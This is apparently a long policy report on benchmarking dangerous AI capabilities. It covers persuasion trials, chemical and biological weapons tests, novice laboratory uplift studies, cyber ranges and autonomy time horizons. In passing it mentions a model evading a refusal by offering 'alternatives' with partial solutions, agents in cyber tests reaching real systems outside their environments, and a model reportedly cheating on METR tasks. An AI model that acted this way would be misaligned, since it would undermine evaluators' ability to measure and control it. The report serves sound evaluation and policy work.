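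$$d_j = x_j - \hat{x}(g_j)$$

is large for a mediocre model that someone has trained heavily on attack software, the case that Vanschoren's first tier could miss. If the gaps reappear on a fresh set of questions, and agree with other evidence such as trials with people, the benchmark is providing information that a general test cannot. If they don't, the regulator could save money by using the general test.

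More recent work suggests that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They checked whether tests of the same concept ranked models similarly (convergent validity) and whether tests of different concepts agreed less (discriminant validity). Safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlated only weakly. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem: tests of "reasoning" often agreed with tests of "knowledge" as closely as tests with the same label agreed with each other. In some cases, sharing a format, such as multiple choice, made two benchmarks agree more than sharing a subject did.

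One of their examples is BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Its accuracy score ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other tests of bias. Ren and colleagues' results suggest why. Accuracy had a 76.8% correlation with general capability on the questions where the text supplies the answer, which mostly test reading, and a −37.3% correlation on the ambiguous ones. Yet developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias. The study by Desai and colleagues covers only single-turn tasks, so it doesn't show how well tests of multi-step hacking would fare. Still, a standards body could reasonably ask for this kind of analysis before approving a benchmark.

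### What common benchmarks cover

A set of tests can also leave out most of what the law is concerned with, even if each item is valid. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six common benchmarks with the code of practice under the EU AI Act. Its 194,955 questions came from BBQ, TruthfulQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, and three others on reasoning, common sense and expert knowledge. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities in the code, if any, each question appeared to test.

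Most of the questions concerned everyday failings. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact), and 31.2% tested unreliable performance. The shares across all categories add up to more than 100% because a question can belong to several. Prandi and colleagues then grouped the categories under the code's four systemic risks. The last column of the table counts only questions on the capabilities most closely related to each risk. For loss of control, these are autonomy, self-reasoning, evading oversight, self-replication and AI research.

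| Systemic risk | Questions assigned | Share of all questions | Questions on the core capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 16 |

The 88.2% figure for manipulation is misleading because almost all of it comes from questions on hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. Most of the figure for loss of control comes from 813 questions on "misalignment", which largely test knowledge of ethical theory from philosophy exams. No questions covered evading oversight, self-replication or AI research.

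Prandi and colleagues checked the language model's sorting of questions against human experts on a sample of 597. Agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. That is good enough for the large categories, but the check is almost worthless for the small ones. A random sample of 597 would most likely contain none of the 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, for example. The count in that category also depends on how narrowly the judge reads it, such as whether it includes an ordinary exam question about viruses. In addition, the paper's totals for hallucination differ by about 2,000 between two tables. These problems don't change the main result, because even a tenfold undercount would leave weapons and hacking with a tiny share of the questions.

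The choice of benchmarks limits the result more than the judge does. Four of the six are general tests, and the other two, BBQ and TruthfulQA, test for social bias and common misconceptions. Prandi and colleagues left out a biosecurity test, listed as SecureBio, that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported using. They also knew of confidential evaluations by outside specialists. The study therefore shows that a company cannot use popular public benchmarks alone to demonstrate compliance. It doesn't show that nobody tests for these dangers, and purpose-built tests for weapons, hacking and autonomous action exist.

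### Manipulation and loss of control

Harmful manipulation and loss of control have the least developed benchmarks. This is a difficulty for Vanschoren's proposal, which relies on quick checks for these two risks.

Loss of control becomes hard to benchmark at the third design step, because experts have to guess at the bottleneck. Investigators have long experience of where cyberattacks fail, but there is much less evidence about what stops a model from escaping human control. Human baselines are also hard to find. An engineer can try to copy a program to a new server, which gives a comparison for part of self-replication, but no human specialises in hiding a model's reasoning from its monitors. For now, evaluators can test components such as autonomy, and should describe the results as evidence about those components only.

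Manipulation is also difficult to measure because the outcome of interest, a change in what somebody believes or does, isn't in the model's answer. A question set can test whether a model recognises a persuasive technique, and a second model can rate the first model's arguments, but neither shows that the first model would persuade a person.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion directly in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Compared with that group, the AI models moved people by about 13 points. Elite debaters, who had researched the topics in advance and could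 win bonuses of up to £1,000, moved them by 8.3 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it lost its advantage and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The same model can therefore perform at a superhuman or merely expert level depending on the speed and length limits in the test harness, so a regulator would have to specify those limits. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell which ones were false.

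When the researchers contacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on a new donation. A regulator worried about one conversation before an election would look at the 12.9-point figure. The 1.9-point figure matters more for lasting changes in public opinion, although nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

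The study has its own construct validity problem. It measured persuasion on ordinary political questions and a charitable appeal, and much persuasion of that kind is legitimate. Harmful manipulation would also involve deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, which researchers cannot freely do to volunteers. The participants were paid to have a long text conversation with a stranger, whereas people outside the study may stop reading. Test designers also have to decide whether to give the model information about its target. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports one study that found tailored messages significantly more persuasive and another that found only small effects.

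Trials of this size are too expensive to repeat for every model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such studies periodically to assess the overall risk, and applying the results to representative models. A regulator could also use each trial to check whether a cheap automated test ranks models in the same order. An obvious candidate is a count of factual claims, which accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect across the 13 experimental conditions in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. A benchmark based on the count might therefore predict changes of opinion fairly well but mispredict what people go on to do.

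## Testing for help with chemical and biological weapons

Tests of whether a model can help with chemical and biological weapons are better developed than tests for manipulation. They range from multiple-choice questions that a computer marks in minutes to trials in which people work in a laboratory for weeks. Developers mostly use the cheaper tests, so a regulator who wants to rely on their scores has to know how well a question set predicts what someone could do in a laboratory with the model's help.

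### Multiple-choice questions

The best-known question set is WMDP. In the study by Ren and colleagues, it ranked models in much the same order as their general ability did. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,157 questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which cost more than 200,000 dollars to produce. Specialists first described how an attack in each field might unfold, then wrote questions on what the attacker would need to know at each stage. Every question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses gets about 25%.

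Anyone can download the questions, so they must not teach people how to make weapons. The team asked about knowledge one step away from the dangerous part, such as earlier research that leads towards it or a single component. The team dropped questions that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more specialists then screened every biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped to check the set against American export controls.

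A test that leaves out dangerous knowledge is useful only if its scores predict whether a model has that knowledge. Li and colleagues gave two open models 122 of the biology questions they had removed from the public test. Both models did about as well on these as on the public questions, before and after the researchers applied "unlearning", a method for removing chosen knowledge from a trained model. The public questions can therefore stand in for more sensitive ones, though the evidence comes from two fairly small models and both sets are multiple choice.

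Unlearning also makes a low score harder to interpret. It cut one model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, barely above guessing, while its score on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.5 points. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. After unlearning, that is true only while the knowledge stays removed, and someone with a copy of the model could try to train it back in. A regulator would want to know whether a developer had used unlearning to get a low score.

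High scores are now normal and are harder to interpret than low ones. A model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into the steps of making a weapon, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) described WMDP as largely saturated and thought its questions often resembled a science quiz.

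The version of WMDP in use has also changed. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on unlearning, lists subsets that add up to about 3,670 questions, nearly 500 fewer than in the original WMDP paper. A rule that referred to WMDP would have to specify the version.

### Laboratory troubleshooting

Someone who knows the textbooks may still not know why an experiment has failed. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests some of this practical knowledge with multiple-choice questions on reading figures, handling DNA sequences and planning experiments. For one part, FutureHouse inserted errors into published laboratory protocols and asked the model to find them. Ho and Berg doubt that invented errors resemble real ones, and they point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. FutureHouse did not design LAB-Bench to measure dangerous abilities. Models had largely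 saturated it too by mid-2025.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to what a regulator would want. Its 322 questions, many with images, cover problems that arise in virology laboratories, and the answers are meant to be impossible to find online. The test focuses on methods with dual-use potential and excludes openly hazardous material. Ho and Berg cite an average score of 22.1% for expert virologists answering questions in their own specialities with internet access.

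That is lower than the 25% expected from guessing on WMDP, but the formats differ. Some question tests from SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind VCT, ask for a written answer, which evaluators mark against a rubric. Others ask the model to pick out every correct statement from a list. A model that guesses has a chance of only $(1/2)^5$, or about 3%, of getting a list of five statements entirely right.

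Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, SecureBio tested the model with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. The model scored higher on VCT than every expert who had taken the test, which only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. It also scored above the experts on three related tests.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5's score | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52.0% | 0% |
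| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% | 0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with pathogens of high concern | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Biology | Very rare expert knowledge | 53.2% | 4.9% |

The human baselines rest on less data than they appear to, because experts often answered only some of the questions. SecureBio mentions one expert who was an exception to the model's lead on World Class Biology, but that expert had answered only two questions. Evaluations also use different versions of VCT. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers tests of an AI model called Beam, lists 279 questions in the full test but uses only the 107 that need no images. Experts scored 21.1% on those 107.

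Refusals can badly distort these scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on human pathogens, but outscored GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. If refusals counted as errors, its score would be below 10%, which would mostly reflect how often the model refused. Scoring only the answered questions leaves out the refused ones, which may well be the most dangerous.

SecureBio also gives models tasks to carry out with software tools, such as designing DNA or writing code for a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 outperformed the median expert on these. On a separate set of protein-design tasks, it refused so often, even with the content filter off, that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. In some of these refusals, the model declined the request but then offered an "alternative" that contained part of the solution. A scoring program that only looked for a statement of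 refusal would record such a response as safe.

### Dual-use chemistry

Most of these tests concern biology. DualChem covers chemistry because the US government chose chemistry as the first subject for its partnership with Scale AI. According to materials Scale shared with FedScoop, earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem's 600 questions are realistic and their purpose is ambiguous. Such questions are harder for developers to handle, because a model that refused them all would be of little use to chemists.

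FedScoop gives no score for human chemists, so it is hard to tell how impressive the models' accuracy of about 50%, or 67% for the best, is. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. Accuracy figures alone can't show this, because they measure the model's replies, not what a novice can do with them.

The results on models' judgement of risk are easier to act on. Models differed significantly from experts in how serious they rated the dual-use questions, and they usually answered even the questions they had flagged. A safeguard that depends on the model's assessment of risk can therefore fail because the assessment is wrong, or because the model answers regardless. Training models to rate risk more accurately would fix only the first problem.

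### What the companies' tests left out

Ho and Berg's review covered the biological tests of eight AI companies as they stood in June 2025. Question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. As far as the reviewers knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.

Outsiders could not interpret many of the remaining tests. In one Anthropic trial, for example, participants using only the internet scored 25%, and the company set a threshold at five times that performance, which would be 125%. Since Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, readers could not tell what the threshold meant. Ho and Berg accept that some details have to stay secret for safety reasons, but there is little safety reason to withhold the range of possible scores.

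Ho and Berg's other main criticism was that the tests barely covered physical work. Making a biological weapon may require manual skills that people learn only by practice, and a well-equipped laboratory that is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed, neither of which a written test measures. They were unsure how much these obstacles would hold back a real attacker, partly because many people already have access to laboratories.

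They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could help amateurs make biological weapons. They also thought that Anthropic was largely justified in applying stronger protections to Claude Opus 4, because nobody could rule the danger out. These conclusions are compatible, since a precaution requires less evidence than a finding that a model is dangerous. They suggested gathering stronger evidence through regular trials in a physical laboratory, perhaps every six months.

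### Trials with novices

Early uplift studies were small and used written work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) mentions a classroom exercise that had no control group, and a comparison of small groups with and without GPT-4 that found no statistically significant effect. A more recent study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a large effect. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But the participants did these tasks on a computer, so the result does not answer the objection about physical work.

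Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran their trial in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous content. The other 76 participants had the internet but no AI.

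For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference means very little, since two more successes in the first group would have reversed it.

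The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.059$). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. People with models also had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers monitored.

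Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models making people somewhat less successful or more than doubling their success.

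The trial was too small for the success rates that occurred. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them to complete the core tasks. At the actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A much larger trial would be impractical. The combined analysis puts the improvement on the core sequence at a factor of 1.32, which would raise 6.6% to about 8.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly

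$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 2{,}500$$

people in each group. No regulator could require that for every new model. Recording how far each participant gets, as Hong and colleagues did, is a cheaper way to learn more from a small trial.

The participants' chat logs partly explain the weak result. Models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Few people completed that task or the virus production, so the models helped least at something close to what the Frontier Model Forum calls the bottleneck. Some participants also used the models poorly. Two in five never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so lack of use can't be the whole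 explanation.

The trial does not rule out a danger from the models of 2026. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and newer models have since outscored every expert on VCT. People with more practice or better tools might also get more help from the same model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

A higher VCT score doesn't show that a newer model would get novices past the point where the trial's participants failed. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial didn't test whether they could have obtained one, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. The trial gives firmer evidence about benchmarks, because Hong and colleagues chose the models for their strong results on VCT and parts of LAB-Bench, and those results did not lead to a comparable improvement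 in the laboratory.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* proposes criteria for deciding how much uplift is too much, which even a precise estimate of uplift would not settle. The criteria concern people with at least minimal scientific training and scenarios aimed at 100 casualties or more. One criterion is whether the model's instructions match those of a teacher with a doctorate, and a question set could provide evidence on this. Another is whether users succeed with a given frequency, which only a trial with people could test.

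### Deciding after the scores stop helping

Developers release models faster than anyone can run eight-week trials, so they still need quicker tests. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, found that many biology benchmark tasks are no longer informative. They used item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each model. In a common version of the method, the probability that a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly is

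$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The information that the question provides about the model's ability is $a^2P(1-P)$. A question that the model gets right half the time is therefore about 13 times as informative as an equally sharp one that it gets right 98% of the time.

Ellison and colleagues found that models still perform differently on some difficult tasks, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks. A regulator could learn more from a small set of such tasks than from thousands of questions that every leading model answers correctly.

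Anthropic's decisions in 2026 show how a developer proceeds when many of its tests are saturated. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on its policy, a model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known types of weapon. The second, CB-2, concerns novel weapons.

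According to *Section 2*, from the same notes, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. It still concluded that catastrophic risk was low, but this involved judgement because the model had saturated many of the tests. The decision is easier for later models because the company can apply the CB-1 protections without establishing exactly how capable each one is. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 5.5, giving it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5.

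Anthropic also compares new models with stronger ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the model's safety tests, concludes that Opus 4.8 does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This is the kind of relative assessment the Frontier Model Forum describes.

CB-2 is harder to assess because no result from a stronger model has settled the question. In an assessment reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The company also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

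Tests designed around novices are a poor guide to this risk. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which working scientists had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned the users, though it could not say that they intended harm. It described the cases as evidence of what the models can do, not as proof that anyone would use them to make a weapon.

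The wording of CB-2 has changed too. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, records that the earlier text referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new text, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but on a plain reading the new standard is harder to meet, because a model could greatly help such a team without replacing its best specialists.

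These decisions now depend mostly on human judgement. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, examined Anthropic's conclusion that this later model was also below CB-2. Anthropic based that conclusion mainly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts, in which the model failed to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical guidance. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026.

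A regulator could rerun an automated test on its own computers, but to check a decision like this one, it would need the red-teaming records and specialists able to judge them. It would also have to find out how hard the testers had tried, since the decision depends on what the model failed to do.

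## Testing for cyberattack and autonomous action

Hacking is easier to test than laboratory work because a model can carry out the whole task on computers that the evaluators control. A program can check whether the attack worked, so evaluators don't have to guess from written answers what would happen in practice. But these tests have many more settings than a question set, and changing any of them can affect the score.

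### How a step-by-step test works

In an agent test, the model runs commands and uses the result of each to choose the next, whereas a question set only scores the model's answers. An agent test can go on for hours.

Evaluators first build an environment, usually one or more virtual computers without internet access, and then choose the tools. For its simulated networks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a standard agent program and Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common hacking tools, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Long runs produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the agent program also compresses the earlier parts.

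The evaluators also have to set a budget, normally in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt on short hacking tasks and 100 million on a simulated network. The budget strongly affects the results. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models and found that each doubling of the computation they used added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off.

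A score at 100 million tokens indicates what an attacker could do at that level of spending, and an attacker with more money could do more. A run of that size cost only about 85 dollars with Claude Opus 4.6, so ten attempts would fit under the 1,000-dollar ceiling that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest for a regulatory test. Building the network costs extra.

Designers of long tasks also have to decide whether to give partial credit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the scoring program checks for 16 capabilities, ranging from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. A model gets five attempts at each flaw and receives full marks if it shows the last capability in any of them. Otherwise, its mark is the number of different capabilities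 it showed across the five attempts, divided by 16. A model that showed four capabilities in one attempt and two others in another would get 6/16, or 37.5%, without completing an attack.

A regulator could easily misread such a score. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench but did not achieve full control on any of the 41 tasks. The leading American models averaged 76.2% and achieved full control on 20 tasks. Another benchmark, ExploitGym, gives no partial credit. A model passes one of its 869 challenges only if it runs its own code on the target and a second AI agent confirms that it used the intended flaw.

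Partial credit is more useful for tracking progress because it separates models that would all score zero if only completed tasks counted. For a legal threshold about completed attacks, counting only completed tasks measures something closer to the harm. A standard could require both scores.

### From capture-the-flag to real flaws

The simplest agent tests of hacking are capture-the-flag exercises. *Cybench* (2024) collected 40 of them from four professional-level competitions. Many were too hard for the models of the time, so *Cybench* divided each task into subtasks that showed how far a model had got. The researchers tested eight models and ran the best two with four different harnesses.

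AISI has a larger collection of tasks, sorted by the experience a person would need to do them. It uses 70 of them to make comparisons over time: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years' experience and 8 for experts with more than ten. A score for each group is easier to relate to a legal threshold than an overall percentage is, because company thresholds often describe the kind of person whose work a model could do.

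Models have advanced quickly through these levels. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. OpenAI has retired its internal capture-the-flag test because its models had saturated it.

Even a hard exercise of this kind tests one skill in isolation, and the player knows that somebody has left a way in. Benchmarks built from real software flaws are less artificial. *CyberGym* (2025) uses 1,507 flaws previously found in 188 software projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the flaw, and has to write a test that triggers the flaw. The best combinations of model and harness succeeded on about 20% of the flaws.

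CyberGym also led to the discovery of 34 previously unknown flaws, or "zero-days", and 18 incomplete repairs. This is good evidence of construct validity, because the models were doing real security work. The test can therefore also produce dangerous output, which evaluators have to store safely and report to the software's maintainers.

Triggering a flaw is still well short of an attack, and in CyberGym the model is told what to look for. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the process, using 920 flaws from 139 projects to test whether a model can find a flaw, demonstrate it and then repair it. Including repairs makes the benchmark useful to defenders too. But attackers and defenders need many of the same skills, so a regulator can't tell from a high score which group a model will help more.

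### Simulated networks

A real intruder has to combine these skills over many steps. Evaluators test this on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on four connected subnetworks. To reach the final objective, a model must complete 32 steps, including exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, so evaluators can see where each attempt ended.

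In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed it twice as often.

| Model | Date of report | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
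| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |

Ten attempts leave a wide margin of error. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported an earlier AISI result for GPT-5.5 of 2 out of 10.

Because the attack has 32 steps, its completion rate is very sensitive to small changes in the model's reliability at each step. If a model had the same chance $q$ of completing each step, independently of the others, its chance of completing all 32 would be $q^{32}$. A completion rate of 30% would require $q \approx 0.963$ and a rate of 60% would require $q \approx 0.984$, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step would double the completion rate.

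Some steps are much harder than others. The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts. Three attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that this result doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The difference would matter to a regulator, because a criminal could supply the plan for a model that has the hacking skill.

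AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computing part and never reached the industrial equipment, so its failure was not evidence that it would be bad at attacking such equipment. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

The ranges also help estimate how long a dangerous ability stays behind a company's safeguards. AISI found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones three months after Mythos Preview first did, though it succeeded only once and typically got about halfway. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3 for download, according to TechInformed. Regulators therefore can no longer rely on monitoring or account bans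 to control who uses it.

### What an undefended range leaves out

The Last Ones has no security staff or defensive software, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. The evaluators also give the model access to the network at the start. In the earlier water-supplier scenario, the bottleneck was moving through the network without raising an alarm, which this range does not test. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but AISI cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

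Many real organisations probably have networks like that, so the result is still worrying. But a law aimed at attacks on banks or power stations would need a harder test. AISI is adding active monitoring and real-time responses to its ranges, partly because undefended ranges will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

Other researchers have started to add defences. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) includes targets with security software. The AI systems it tested could alter their attacks to get past this software, but they left warning signs, struggled with long sequences of steps, and their results varied widely between runs. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) uses a second AI agent as the defender. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as the attacker, compromised both test networks when they were undefended.

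An AI defender makes a test more realistic but harder to standardise. The attacker's score depends on the defender's ability, and if the defender responds differently each time, each model faces a different test. A regulator could use the same defending model and instructions for a year and average each attacker's scores over many runs. The following year's scores would not be comparable with these unless some older models were also run on the new test.

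More realism also makes containment more important, since agents in cyber tests have already reached real systems outside their test environments.

### The evidence for Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of concern for cyber ability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks for them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. "Hardened" means the system's makers have added protections against attack.

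On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later with restrictions on its most advanced cyber abilities.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the benchmark uses published software flaws, so descriptions of them may have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI gives an example in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw in the task, recalled a different published flaw and used that one. The company therefore built a second version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in the process.

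OpenAI also tested Astra on 22 targets modelled on software in its internal systems: 14 parsers, which read files; five runtimes, which run other programs; and three egress proxies, which control the traffic leaving a network. Astra broke 10 of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown, so memorisation cannot explain much of the result.

The evidence closest to the definition came from attacks on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then realised that this version lacked some normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test,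 Astra started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

The outside evidence is more mixed. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. On a smaller set of tasks, Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but it succeeded only 52% of the time at evading detection, which AISI's undefended ranges don't measure.

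OpenAI's finding goes somewhat beyond the published results, because the first condition refers to "many" hardened systems and the company describes complete attacks on two. Irregular's failures may be due to stricter targets or less computing effort, but outsiders can't check, because OpenAI has withheld the product names and configurations to protect systems that may still have the flaws. I think the company was right to apply the rating anyway. Two successes without human help make others likely, and OpenAI shouldn't have delayed stronger safeguards to wait for an attack on a third or fourth product.

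As with Anthropic's decisions on biological weapons, the finding was not based on a single score, and an authority could not check it just by rerunning an automated test. Repeating a 29-hour attack on a current browser would require specialists, secure facilities and a process for reporting any flaws the model found.

### Measuring autonomy by task length

Cyber tests cover one kind of autonomous action. To measure autonomy more generally, METR uses the "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability. Task length is the time a skilled person would take, so a model with a four-hour time horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that the time horizon is not how long the model can run.

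The first step is to find out how long people take. METR has more than 100 software tasks, which take people anything from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The evaluators then run the model on each task and record how often it succeeds. Next they fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly zero for very long ones:

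$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

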